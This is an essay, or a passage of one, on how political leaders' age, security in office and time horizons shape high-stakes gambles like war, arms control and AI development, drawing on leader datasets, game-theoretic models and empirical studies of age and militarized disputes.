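# How a leader's age, job security and time horizon affect high-stakes gambles, from war to AI

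## Leaders' time horizons and how they are measured

Political leaders decide on wars, arms programmes and dangerous technologies, and the results often outlast their time in office and their lives. An 80-year-old president who orders a new weapons programme may live with it for ten years, while a 20-year-old citizen may live with it for sixty. Political scientists study this mismatch through the leader's time horizon, which is how far into the future a leader considers outcomes when making a decision. Most of their evidence concerns war, but the same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI). A government could speed up AI development at some added risk of catastrophe, and medicine developed with AI might lengthen the life of the leader who gave the order.

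In theory, a short time horizon could make a leader either more or less likely to gamble, that is, to choose a chance of large gain and a chance of large loss over a steadier option. Studies of leaders' ages have also reached opposing conclusions. *The age of gerontocracy*, a July 2026 opinion column in The Star, makes the common complaint that old leaders may neglect the long term because they will not be around for it, as when governments set climate targets for 2050 or 2070. It also gives the usual defence that old leaders bring experience. But a leader with few years left also has little time to enjoy the winnings of a gamble, which could make gambling less attractive.

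### Four limits on a horizon

Life expectancy limits how much of the future a leader will personally experience. Expected time in office is usually shorter, and it matters most to leaders who value power itself or who can carry out a policy only while in office. An elected leader who wants another term may look no further than the next election, since voters can reward only what they have noticed by then. But a ruler who cares about his place in history, or about the son who will inherit his throne, has a reason to consider the years after his own death.

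These limits can differ widely for a single person. King Salman of Saudi Arabia is 90, according to Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest* (2026). He has been king since 2015, and by any actuarial table he has few years left, but there is little outward sign that anyone is about to depose him. His successor is also in place. In August 2026 he issued a decree reconstituting the cabinet under his son, Crown Prince and Prime Minister Mohammed bin Salman, as Arab News reported in *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). The king's horizon could run for decades if he cares about the dynasty, but it is a few years if he cares only about what he will live to see.

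Paul Biya of Cameroon is the world's oldest national leader at 93. His eighth term began in November 2025 and could keep him in office until he is nearly 100 (MyJoyOnline, *The world's oldest president left for a 'brief stay' in Europe*, 2026). His legal term may well outlast his life, so we can infer very little about his time horizon from the date of the next presidential election. He also has no obvious heir. In April 2026 parliament restored the post of vice president, whose holder Biya can appoint and dismiss, but he had still not named anyone in August (Associated Press, *Cameroon's President Biya returns after a long stay abroad raises health concerns*, 2026).

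*Introducing Archigos*, the 2009 article by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza that presented the standard dataset on political leaders, describes a run of Haitian presidents who lost office between December 1908 and July 1915. Four went into exile, one went to prison and three died violently. A 45-year-old in that job had perhaps a year in office ahead of him, but decades of life if he could avoid a violent death. An elected president barred by term limits from running again also has little time left in office and may have many years to live, but leaves with a pension.

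Whether a leader's expected time in office or remaining lifespan matters more to a decision depends on what the leader cares about and what is at stake. A leader can lose a border war, be removed from office for it and live comfortably for another thirty years, but a catastrophe that kills everyone would end the leader's life as well as their time in office.

### Exit hazard

Researchers measure these limits with the exit hazard, the yearly chance that a leader leaves office through death or removal. Suppose the hazard is h every year. Let E be the number of years the leader can expect to serve, counting the year of exit as a full one. This year counts as one, and with probability 1 − h the leader is still in office next year and can again expect to serve E years. So E = 1 + (1 − h)E, which gives E = 1/h. A hazard of 10% means ten expected years, and a hazard of 25% means four.

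If death and removal are independent, a leader with a yearly chance of death d and a yearly chance of removal r has a yearly chance of leaving office, or exit hazard, of 1 − (1 − d)(1 − r). This is because a leader stays only by escaping both. To use invented numbers, an old and secure king with d = 15% and r = 1% has an exit hazard of about 16% and can expect a little over six years in office. A 45-year-old president with d = 0.3% and r = 25% has an exit hazard of about 25% and can expect about four years. Their expected times in office differ by only about two years, although nearly all of the king's risk is of death and nearly all of the president's is of removal.

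The formula fails for the president's remaining lifespan, since a yearly death risk of 0.3% would give him 333 more years. Death rates climb with age, so 1/h calculated from today's death rate always overstates how long a person has left. An elected leader's risk of removal also changes over time, staying low for most of the term and then jumping on a date known in advance. A constant hazard is a simplification, and it fits a dictator who might face a coup in any month better than a prime minister with a fixed election date.

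### The records on leaders

Researchers cannot observe a leader's time horizon directly, but they can observe the leader's age, time in office and eventual manner of leaving, and whether the state started disputes in the meantime. Most of them take their data on leaders from the Archigos dataset. The version that Goemans and colleagues described in 2009 covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and contains 3,025 spells in office. A later version, 4.1, is available on the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page and runs to the end of 2015. It has 3,409 entries, according to the documentation of peacesciencer's *Archigos* data, a subset packaged for statistical software. A newer dataset, described in the *Codebook* by Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), goes back to 1789.

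The coders first had to identify the leader, the person who actually exercised power. In parliamentary systems that is normally the prime minister, in presidential and mixed systems the president, and in communist states generally the party chairman. But the person in power did not always hold the formal office. Rafael Trujillo, for example, was not formally president of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, but he ran the country throughout, so the coders kept him as its leader.

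For each leader, they then recorded dates of birth and death, gender, earlier spells in office, the dates and manner of entry and exit, and what happened to the leader in the year after leaving. A regular exit follows the country's own rules and includes retirement, term limits and electoral defeat. An irregular exit breaks those rules, mostly through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Removal by a foreign state and natural death are separate categories. About 65% of spells ended in a regular exit, 19% in an irregular one, 6% in natural death, 2% in retirement through ill health and 2% in removal by another state.

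The manner of exit matters a great deal for what comes next. Goemans and colleagues tabulated the leaders' fates within a year of leaving:

| Manner of exit | Leaders | Unpunished | Exile | Prison | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular (domestic) | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removed by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

If we apply these rates to the invented president with a 25% yearly chance of removal, and suppose that every removal would be irregular, his yearly chance of losing office and being killed is about 5%. That is more than fifteen times the 0.3% risk of death we gave him for his age. How long he lives therefore depends partly on how long he stays in office, which is why Goemans and colleagues object to studies that treat loss of office as the worst thing that can happen to a leader. A risky war that may look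 foolish when we count only the chance of losing the job can make sense to a leader who expects to be killed if he loses office.

We can also use the same data to test whether the hazard is constant. Leaders served 1,523 days on average, a little over four years, which corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 24%. If every leader had faced that hazard every year, the median time in office would be about 1,056 days, but it was 729. The longest-serving 5% lasted more than 16 years, compared with a predicted 12.5 or so. So more leaders left early, and more stayed very long, than we would expect if the hazard were constant. Either the hazard drops as leaders settle in, or some leaders are much safer than others from the start, and we can't tell which from this distribution alone.

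### Why age and time served are imperfect stand-ins

A leader's age, with allowance for health, is a fair guide to how long they will live but a poor guide to how long they will rule. Age also brings other things that might affect decisions about war, such as experience, declining energy and the outlook of a generation. Old leaders are an unusual group too, because those still in power at 85 have often survived many attempts to remove them or rule in a system that makes removal very hard.

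Time served is in some ways a worse measure of a leader's time horizon, because it counts the years past rather than the years left. After seven years in office, an American president in a second consecutive term has one year left, while a dictator may be past the dangerous early period. How a leader came to power is a better clue. Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who came to power irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly.

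Exit records also group different cases together. A leader who retires in favour of a chosen heir and one whom voters throw out both count as regular exits, though the first could see the end coming and the second perhaps could not. *Regular Turnover Details* addresses this gap with one variable for the means of exit and another for the relationship between the outgoing leader and the successor. But how a leader left is known only afterwards, and decisions depend on what the leader expected at the time. Cause and effect also run in both directions, since a leader may start a conflict because their hold on office looks insecure, and the conflict may then change how secure it is.

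Researchers usually measure leaders' behaviour by counting militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014. Its coders identify and date single incidents and group related ones into disputes, which takes considerable judgment. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* revised more than 72% of the entries in an earlier version to fit the project's own rules, and recommended dropping 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total. The number of disputes a leader started is also a poor measure of how much the leader was risking, because a naval patrol that one side regards as a threat and an armed raid can each count as a dispute.

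### Regime types

The kind of regime affects both a leader's risk of losing office and the penalty for failure. In a democracy, citizens can remove the leader through competitive elections, and a leader who loses normally returns to private life. In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments and policy, and no dependable timetable or procedure exists for removing them. In other dictatorships, a party, junta or royal family shares control with the leader. Its members may be able to replace the leader, and they have their own interest in what happens after the leader is gone.

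Much research uses a cruder split between democracies and non-democracies. Goemans and colleagues point out that the second group then includes Saudi Arabia's monarchy, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Mobutu's Zaire, which have little else in common. Major political changes can also have little effect on the usual scores. Cuba's score on Polity, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), moved only from −9 to −7 when Castro took power.

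### How old leaders are now

Pew Research Center found a median age of 63 among the leaders of 186 United Nations member states as of 14 June 2026. Two were in their nineties, 15 in their eighties and 34 in their seventies, so a little over a quarter were 70 or older. Eight were in their thirties, and the youngest was Nepal's prime minister, Balen Shah, at 36. Donald Trump turned 80 that day, and 16 leaders were older than he was.

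Six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons had leaders over 70: Donald Trump of the United States at 80, Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel at 76, Narendra Modi of India at 75, Shehbaz Sharif of Pakistan at 74, Vladimir Putin of Russia at 73, and Xi Jinping of China at 72. Keir Starmer of the United Kingdom was 63, Emmanuel Macron of France was 48, and Kim Jong-un of North Korea was 44.

These figures are from June, and some offices will have changed hands since. The two oldest leaders were still in office in the autumn. King Salman made judicial appointments in late October (Arab News, *King Salman appoints Sheikh Abdulmohsen bin Mohammed Al-Maiouf to Board of Grievances*, 2026), and Biya signed a decree on 9 November calling legislative elections (The Rio Times, *Cameroon Sets February 7 Elections*, 2026).

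Populations are much younger than their leaders. The median age of Americans was 38.5 in 2022, according to GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth*, about four decades below Trump's present age. The gap is wider in Cameroon, where Biya has ruled since 1982 and more than 70% of the population is under 35, according to the Associated Press. Regime type complicates any comparison between old and young leaders, since Pew found that seven of the ten oldest leaders governed countries classed as "not free" by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties.

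### Citizens' long-run interests

We can judge whether a leader's horizon is too short by comparing it with citizens' long-run interests, which here means the rest of citizens' own lives plus whatever they care about in their descendants' lives. A 20-year-old Cameroonian may live another forty years or more. An 85-year-old citizen has no more time left than an old president, and most of that citizen's stake in the distant future lies in children and grandchildren.

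The definition deliberately gives no weight to future people whom nobody alive today cares about, though some philosophers would insist on counting them. Under this definition, an old leader's interests may still match those of the young quite well if the leader cares enough about what comes after. The definition also doesn't imply that caution is always right, because citizens with long lives ahead have more years to lose if a gamble goes wrong but also more years to enjoy the gains if it goes right.

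## How a shorter horizon changes the value of a gamble

Whether a short horizon makes a leader keener to gamble depends on which it shrinks more, the possible loss or the possible gain.

### The acceptance threshold

We can compare the two with the acceptance threshold, the lowest chance of success at which a given leader prefers the gamble. Let V0 be the value the leader puts on the status quo, Vs the value of a successful gamble and Vf the value of a failed one. If the chance of success is p, the gamble is worth pVs + (1 − p)Vf. The leader is indifferent when this equals V0, and solving for p gives

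p = (V0 − Vf) / (Vs − Vf).

If the status quo is worth 10, success 15 and failure 0, the gamble has a higher expected value than the status quo only when the chance of success is above 10/15, or 67%. A leader with a low threshold will gamble at poor odds.

The same equation can be written as p / (1 − p) = (V0 − Vf) / (Vs − V0). The left side is the odds of success, and the right side is what the leader would lose by failing divided by what he would gain by succeeding. The leader in the example has 10 to lose and 5 to gain, so he needs odds of two to one. A shorter horizon can change the threshold only by changing the ratio of loss to gain.

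To put numbers on the three values, suppose a leader receives a benefit of b for each year in office, faces a constant exit hazard h, and cares equally about every year he serves. He can then expect 1/h years in office, which are worth b/h to him. Economists usually get the same mathematics from exponential discounting, in which each year counts for a fixed percentage less than the year before. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, complained that political scientists had done little work on trade-offs over time beyond borrowing this model, although people's choices depart from it in known ways. The leaders below are therefore idealised, and their thresholds are useful mainly for comparing leaders.

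### When the stakes last as long as the leader

Suppose that a gamble's success would double the yearly benefits of office and its failure would end them at once. A leader with a yearly hazard of 50% can expect two years in office. At one unit of benefit a year, the status quo is worth 2, success 4 and failure nothing, so the threshold for gambling is a 50% chance of success. A leader with a hazard of 5% can expect twenty years, so the values become 20, 40 and 0, and the threshold is still 50%. In general, with a yearly benefit b and a hazard h, the threshold is (b/h) / (2b/h), which is 50% whatever the hazard.

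A short horizon does not by itself make a leader reckless, because a ruler with two years left has as little to gain from a gamble as he has to lose.

The threshold does depend on the size of the prize. If success would triple the yearly benefits, the threshold falls to 33% at every horizon, and if it would raise them by only a fifth, the threshold rises to 83%. The second figure may be closer to the truth for many rulers, since a dictator who is already rich will hardly enjoy life twice as much after conquering a province. But this, too, applies equally to rulers aged 45 and 85.

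### When gains and costs come at different times

The cancellation fails if the good and bad results arrive at different times. Consider a policy with gains now and a harm in 15 years. A leader who cares only about his time in office weights the harm by the probability that he will still be there, (1 − h)^15. With a 10% hazard this is 0.9^15, or 0.206, so he gives the harm about a fifth of its full weight. (The weight is 0.22 if the risk applies continuously instead of once a year.) For a person with a 1.5% hazard, the weight is 0.985^15, or 0.80. That hazard implies an expected 67 years, roughly what a 20-year-old citizen might hope for. The 0.80 probably understates how much the citizen cares, because few people in their twenties die within 15 years.

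Now suppose the government builds a dam cheaply, which saves one unit today but costs three units in 15 years if the dam is unsound. To the citizen, success is worth 1 and failure is worth 1 − 3 × 0.80, or −1.4. With the status quo at 0, the citizen's threshold is a 1.4/2.4, or 58%, chance that the dam is sound. To the leader, failure is worth 1 − 3 × 0.206, or about 0.38, which is still better than no dam, so he will build it even if he is sure it is unsound. If we double the cost of failure to six units, the leader's threshold is 19% and the citizen's is 79%.

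The same leader becomes timid when the cost comes first and the benefit later. Suppose a sea wall costs one unit today and may save three in 15 years. For the citizen, it is worth building if it has a 42% chance of working. The leader values even certain success at only 0.62 units, less than the wall's cost, so he refuses to build it. His horizon is the same in both decisions, though a critic could call him reckless over the dam and overcautious over the sea wall.

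A leader's reason to avoid a later harm also depends on whether it would reach him after he leaves office. The 45-year-old president in the earlier example has a 25% chance of being removed each year and a 0.3% chance of dying. His chance of still being president in 15 years is only about 1%, but his chance of being alive is about 96%. If the dam is upstream of his retirement home, he has nearly every reason to build it properly. He has much less reason to care about harm that would affect only whoever is in office by then.

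### When success makes office safer

In the cases so far, the gamble did not change the exit hazard, but some gambles do. A victory abroad may silence a leader's rivals, for instance, while a defeat brings him down. If success lowers the hazard from h0 to hs and failure ends his time in office, then V0 is b/h0, Vs is b/hs and Vf is zero, so the threshold is hs/h0.

In an invented example, a leader with a hazard of 54% can expect 1.85 years in office, and one with a hazard of 14% can expect 7.1. If a successful gamble would cut the first leader's hazard to 14%, his threshold is 14/54, or 26%, so he will accept odds of almost three to one against him. A leader who already has a hazard of 14% and could reduce it to 9% has a threshold of 9/14, or 64%. In this kind of gambling for survival, the insecure leader has less to lose, as in the first case, but he also has far more to gain, because success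 would nearly quadruple his expected time in office.

Whether a short horizon makes a leader more willing to gamble depends on why it is short. *The Politics of Diversion*, a study of how the risk of losing power affects the use of force, did find that short horizons make leaders aggressive. The old, secure king of the earlier example, however, would be very cautious. He has a 15% yearly chance of death and a 1% chance of removal, which gives him an exit hazard of 15.85%. Even a triumph that removed every threat to his throne would lower it only to 15%, so his threshold for such a gamble is about a 95% chance of success. The 45-year-old president can expect a similar time in office, but if a successful gamble cut his risk of removal from 25% to 5%, his exit hazard would fall from about 25% to about 5%, and his threshold would be only 21%.

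Both thresholds leave out what happens to leaders after they fall. Exile, prison or death would lower Vf, though an insecure leader may face the same fate if he does nothing. A gamble that could lengthen the king's life would also change the 15% in his calculation.

### Restraint between rivals

Many of the most important gambles involve a rival who can respond. Two states that agree to limit a weapon are both better off keeping the limit than racing, but each would do better still by cheating while the other complies. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a leader receives a benefit of 3 a year while both sides comply, 5 while only he cheats, 1 once both are racing, and less than 1 if only the other side cheats. He gets more by cheating in any single year, but he may get less over many years because the rival can respond by abandoning the agreement for good.

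Say the rival needs n years to notice and respond. The leader will still be in office then with a probability of (1 − h)^n. Under a constant hazard, this number is also the share of his expected time in office that comes after the response. If we call it s, cheating brings him an average of 5(1 − s) + s a year, which is 5 − 4s, and compliance brings him 3. He complies if s is at least one half. With T as the payoff for cheating, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual racing, the general patience condition is

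(1 − h)^n ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

A leader with a 10% hazard meets the condition if the rival responds within a year, since 0.9 is well above 0.5. Over his ten expected years, he gets 30 by complying and only 14 by cheating. If the rival takes eight years, the left side falls to 0.9^8, or 0.43, and he cheats because cheating brings him about 33 instead of 30. The longest lag at which he still complies is about six and a half years. A leader with a hazard of 54% would cheat even if the response came within a year, while a person with a hazard of 1.5% would comply even with a lag of 45 years.

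Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the condition in continuous time, where the discount rate multiplied by the lag must not exceed the logarithm of a ratio of payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, that limit is the logarithm of 2, which allows a lag of 6.9 years at a discount rate of 10%. In his model, as in the calculation above, both sides race forever after one act of cheating. This is the harshest response in the game, and the two sides would need more patience to keep cooperating under a milder one.

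Faster detection can therefore make up for a leader's short horizon. Fearon's example is the Cold War. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s, and the two sides did little serious bargaining over arms. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests was much easier to enforce, because each side could readily tell if the other had resumed testing and could then resume its own. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to bargain over missiles and missile defences.

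### Why patience can prevent an agreement

The patience condition is about whether leaders will keep an agreement they already have. They first have to agree on its terms, and Fearon's main argument is that a long horizon makes reaching agreement harder.

In Fearon's model, two states prefer either of two agreements to none, but each favours a different one. They hold out against each other, suffering the losses of having no agreement, until one concedes. The state that holds out longer gains the difference between the better and the worse agreement in every future year. A patient state gives those years more weight, so it has more to gain by holding out. It also minds waiting less. Fearon found that the expected delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

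In one of his examples, the better agreement is worth 20% more to each side than the worse one, and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium of the game, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year and an expected wait of one year. If we put a discount rate of 1.5% into the same formula, the chance of agreement within a year falls to 14% and the expected wait rises to nearly seven years. With a rate of 54%, the expected wait is about ten weeks.

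Holding out is a gamble, since a state pays for the standoff every year and may still end up with the worse terms. Fearon thought the early nuclear arms race looked like this. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, knew the race was costly, but Dulles argued in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that America should not give away its advantage for little in return. Impatient leaders would have had less reason to wait for the Soviets to weaken. Deadlines can also make negotiators less willing to hold out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired.

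The result is less secure than the patience condition because it depends on the two sides having only two agreements to choose from. If they can propose any compromise and each knows how much the other values an agreement, they settle at once in most bargaining models, however patient they are. If they are unsure about each other, some models produce long standoffs and others produce none. Fearon also cautioned that leaders' personal impatience probably explains little of the difference between states, compared with unstable governments, elections and changing circumstances. This is a good reason to be cautious about treating his discount rate as one leader's risk of leaving office.

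Still, longer horizons may delay an agreement even though they would make it easier to enforce. Two secure young rulers, for example, might spend years refusing to sign an arms agreement.

### Long horizons and preventive war

A long horizon can also be a reason to attack. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may prefer to fight now, while it has the better chance of winning. The rival may be unable to prevent this war by promising not to exploit its future strength, because it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong.

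Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, published in 2011, took a model of this problem that Fearon had proposed in 1995 and tested it on students. Two players divide a resource worth 1 in every round. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player can accept it or fight. Fighting costs each of them a fixed amount, c, and the winner keeps the whole resource for all remaining rounds. The rising player's chance of winning a fight is p1 in the first round and p2, which is higher, in every round after that. After each round, the game continues with probability d. The declining player will fight in the first round, whatever the offer, if

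d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)².

A higher d raises the left side and lowers the right, so a longer horizon makes war more likely.

In Tingley's experiment, the rising player's chance of winning went from 30% to 70%, and the cost of fighting was 0.2. When d was 0.7, a player could expect 3.3 rounds. Fighting at once was worth 2.13 to the declining player, while an offer of the entire resource in the first round was worth only 1.56, because that player would do so badly in later rounds. When d was 0.3, a player could expect 1.4 rounds. Fighting was then worth 0.8 and the same offer 1.07, so a deal was possible. The two options were worth the same at d = 0.5.

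Tingley assigned 36 students to each version and paid them according to their results. Experienced players rejected 63% of first offers under the long horizon and 51% under the short one. This difference is in the predicted direction but weak (p = .08 on a one-sided test), and beginners showed no difference. The gap was much clearer for offers of at least 0.7 of the resource, of which experienced players rejected 61% under the long horizon and 35% under the short one. In theory, players with the short horizon should have rejected none of the offers they could expect to receive. They rejected half, which suggests that something besides the horizon, perhaps anger at a stingy offer, also caused fights. The students also knew exactly how power would shift, which no government does.

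Suppose the same payoffs apply to a leader whose rival will overtake his country in ten years, and each round lasts a decade. A leader with a 10% yearly hazard has a 35% chance of reaching the second round, so he can accept a deal. One with a 1.5% hazard has an 86% chance, so he fights. Tingley quotes Streich and Levy as saying that the more weight a declining state gives to the future, the greater its incentive for war now. But a short-sighted leader's restraint is not always good. Tingley also cites Ripsman and Levy, who studied British and French appeasement of Germany before the Second World War and noted that democratic leaders generally have short horizons, which gives them less reason to act against a distant threat.

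Rivals may also have different horizons. Tingley cites 2007 work by Toft on how this difference could lead to civil war. Plausibly, a rebel movement that thinks in generations may reject terms that a government thinking about the next few years considers generous, and each side may then misjudge how long the other will fight.

### Legacy

These calculations cover only the time before the leader dies or leaves office, but many leaders also care about what follows. As a leader's time runs out, the personal stakes shrink while the value of a legacy, such as a place in history or the survival of a dynasty, stays the same. A leader with little time left will therefore give legacy more relative weight.

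Whether this makes him more or less willing to gamble depends on the legacy he has and the one he wants. Two leaders might face the earlier gamble, which either doubles the benefits of office or ends them, and for which the threshold was always 50%. The first has little reputation. Success would make him the man who reunited the nation, which is worth 10 units to him, and failure would cost him 2. The second already has a reputation worth 10 units, which success would raise to 12 and failure would destroy.

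| Leader | Expected years in office | Status quo | Success | Failure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a place in history | 20 | 20 | 50 | −2 | 42% |
| Wants a place in history | 2 | 2 | 14 | −2 | 25% |
| Has a reputation to protect | 20 | 30 | 52 | 0 | 58% |
| Has a reputation to protect | 2 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 75% |

As their time runs out, the first leader becomes bolder and the second more careful. An observer who knew only their ages could not tell them apart.

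Concern for an heir, by contrast, lengthens the leader's horizon. A king with a 10% hazard gave a cost in 15 years a weight of 0.21. If he cares half as much about a cost to his successor as about one to himself, the weight rises to 0.60, and he will examine the dam more closely. He also has a reason to keep an arms agreement even when the rival's response would come after his death. But the heir will rule in the decades when a rising neighbour is strongest, and would live with the terms of any treaty signed today, so the king also has more reason to bargain hard or strike first. Religious or nationalist belief can lengthen the horizon further. A leader who thinks he holds a sacred territory for all future generations has, in effect, an unlimited horizon and may be willing to fight a war of any length.

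### When a short horizon changes the appetite for risk

A short horizon doesn't change a leader's appetite for risk when it reduces the possible loss and the possible gain by the same proportion. This happens when both would last exactly as long as the leader does.

A shorter horizon makes a leader more willing to gamble when it reduces his expected loss more than his expected gain. The harm from failure may come after he has gone, as can happen with a dam, or a rival may be slow to respond to cheating. A leader is also more willing to gamble when he is close to losing office and success could save him, or when he has little reputation to lose and a place in history to win.

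A shorter horizon makes a leader less willing to gamble when it reduces the possible gain more than the possible loss. This happens when the reward would come late, whether from a sea wall, a long standoff over a treaty or a war against a rival who is not yet dangerous. It also happens when the leader still has a reputation to lose.

Old age and insecurity both shorten a leader's horizon, but victory can make an insecure leader safer, while it doesn't increase an old leader's life expectancy. On these grounds alone, we would expect insecure leaders to gamble more readily than old ones. We can't say in general whether old leaders gamble more readily than young ones, because that depends on which gambles they most often face and what they want to leave behind.

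## Do older leaders start more conflicts?

As a group, older leaders start more militarized disputes than younger ones. But when voters in a democracy narrowly choose the older of two candidates, the country is less likely to get into a conflict afterwards than when they narrowly choose the younger one. Both findings can be true because the circumstances that bring older leaders to power may also make conflict more likely.

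### The association between age and disputes

*Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) tested whether a leader's age helped predict if a state would start or escalate a militarized dispute. Both became more likely as leaders got older. The study covered more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. Even 188 countries make only 17,578 different pairs, so the same two states must appear several times on average, in different years or under different leaders.

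Age made the most difference in intermediate regimes, which fall between democracy and dictatorship, but older leaders in democracies were also more likely to start disputes. In personalist regimes, by contrast, the risk of conflict relative to other types of regime declined as the leader aged. This does not necessarily mean that ageing dictators start fewer disputes than they used to.

Horowitz and colleagues attributed the general pattern to older leaders' short time horizons. They argued that an old leader has to build his legacy quickly, so he may accept riskier choices than he otherwise would (quoted in Calin and Prins, 2015, *The Sources of Presidential Foreign Policy Decision Making*). This explanation works only if most old leaders in the data still wanted a place in history and had little reputation to protect.

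It is also hard to tell from a comparison like this whether age caused the disputes. Researchers can adjust for factors they have measured, such as countries' military power or the distance between them, but they can't easily adjust for a public's growing sense that war is coming. That sense might affect both whom the public elects and whether a dispute follows.

### Older leaders as targets

An old leader may also be in more disputes because other governments pick fights with him. *Testing the Biden Hypotheses* (Bak and Palmer 2010) examined which leaders became targets. Its title refers to Joe Biden's warning, as a vice-presidential candidate in 2008, that hostile governments would test the young Barack Obama early in his presidency. Bak and Palmer found, however, that older leaders were more likely to be targeted. According to Calin and Prins, they estimated that a 70-year-old leader's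 risk was on average 26% higher than a 40-year-old's, with the other variables in the model at their averages. This is a modest increase in a rare event. If a country had a 1% yearly chance of threatening the younger leader's state, its chance of threatening the older leader's would be 1.26%.

The effect of age on a leader's risk of becoming a target changed with time in office, and rivals who wanted to test an old leader tended to do so early. A 40-year-old leader was about 41% more likely to become a target after six years in office than after one month, while a 75-year-old was about 6% less likely. The ratio of the 75-year-old's risk to the 40-year-old's therefore fell by about a third over that period.

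Bak and Palmer thought that age should not matter much in itself, because governments threaten the leaders they expect to give in. But how old a leader seems may affect that expectation. *More than a Number* (Byun and Carson, 2023) uses declassified American documents to study how officials in Washington saw three elderly Cold War leaders, Syngman Rhee of South Korea and Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai of China. Meeting a leader in person strongly affected what officials thought of him. If he showed signs of senility, they applied negative stereotypes about old age and judged him harshly, but a leader they had long thought senile could also surprise them by seeming perfectly fit. These impressions affected whether Washington dealt with the leader directly or tried to bypass him. Byun and Carson call how old a leader seems his "perceived agedness", to distinguish it from his actual age.

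They were studying cooperation between governments rather than the outbreak of wars, but the same judgements could lead to conflict without any change in the old leader's own appetite for risk. A government that thinks a president is senile may negotiate with his ministers, who may not be able to commit him to anything, or it may threaten him because it believes he won't respond. If he does respond, the data will include another dispute involving an old leader.

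This could explain Bak and Palmer's result on targets. It explains less well Horowitz and colleagues' finding that older leaders start more disputes. It would fit that finding only if older leaders made the first threat themselves, perhaps because nobody was taking their diplomacy seriously.

### American presidents

The United States is a useful case because we know a lot about its presidents, but there have been few of them. Calin and Prins studied US disputes with other countries from 1918 to 2001. Each of their 9,815 observations pairs the United States with one other country, usually for one year, and 179 of them (1.8%) include the start of a dispute. They controlled for the president's party, whether the other country was a democracy, relative power, distance, how similar the two countries' alliances were, and years since their last dispute.

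Older presidents had more disputes and also started more. The coefficients from one of the study's models imply that a president ten years older than another has nearly twice the odds of a dispute with a given country when he takes office, about one and a half times the odds after three years, and almost the same odds after eight. This roughly matches what Bak and Palmer found across many countries.

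There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. When Calin and Prins also tried a statistical method that allows for the same pair of countries having similar results from year to year, the association between a president's age and the disputes he started fell by more than half, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

The larger problem is that the nearly ten thousand observations come from only 16 presidents. Dwight Eisenhower and Ronald Reagan, the only two in the period who reached 70 in office, account for 59 of the 179 disputes. But Reagan averaged 3.9 disputes a year and Eisenhower 3.5, close to the average of about 3.5 under John F. Kennedy, who took office at 43. Warren Harding, Calvin Coolidge and Herbert Hoover had only three disputes among them in twelve years. All three governed in their fifties, so they make younger presidents look peaceful. They also governed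 between the world wars, when the United States had far fewer commitments abroad. The model doesn't control for the period, so some of the apparent effect of age may come from the country's changing role in the world.

Calin and Prins thought that age was a poor measure of experience. They found that presidents who had been governors, cabinet secretaries or vice presidents were nearly 60% less likely to get into a dispute. But this result depends on two men, because Eisenhower and Kennedy were the only presidents in the data who had held none of these offices. The measure also leaves out Eisenhower's experience as supreme commander of the Allied forces in Europe.

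Potter (2007), in *Does Experience Matter?*, found that the United States became less likely to be involved in international crises as an administration gained time in office. He argued against the ideas that new presidents enjoy a quiet honeymoon and that presidents systematically use foreign crises to win votes. Every president grows older in office, so his result is hard to reconcile with a simple theory in which age makes leaders more aggressive. If age does have that effect, something else about a long-serving administration, such as better advisers or working relationships with foreign governments, would have to outweigh it.

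Potter noted that his result differed in part from the global finding that a leader's age predicts militarized disputes while experience does not. He attributed the difference to the peculiarities of the American case and to how researchers define conflict. In a working-paper version, *Leadership Experience and American Foreign Policy Crises*, he emphasised the definitions, because an international crisis differs from a militarized dispute. The peculiarities of the American case may matter just as much, since Calin and Prins report that Potter's pattern did not hold for the leaders of Israel or the United Kingdom.

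### What happens after close elections

In *Leader age and international conflict*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024) tried to get around the problem that leaders do not come to power at random. They used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff.

One way to study whether older leaders start more conflicts is to look at close national elections between a much older candidate and a much younger one. Countries where the older candidate won by a landslide may have little in common with countries where he lost by one. But a country where he won by 0.3 percentage points is probably much like one where he lost by 0.3 points, because bad weather in a few cities or a late gaffe might have changed either result. If conflict is clearly less common after the older candidate narrowly wins than after he narrowly loses, the most likely reason is that a different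 person took office.

Researchers usually plot the outcome against the margin of victory, fit a line to the elections on each side of zero and measure the gap between the two lines at zero. They only have to assume that the other causes of conflict, such as hostile neighbours or a weak economy, don't change suddenly at that point, not that voters choose leaders at random in general. The assumption would fail if, for instance, governments about to enter a war could rig close elections in favour of the older candidate.

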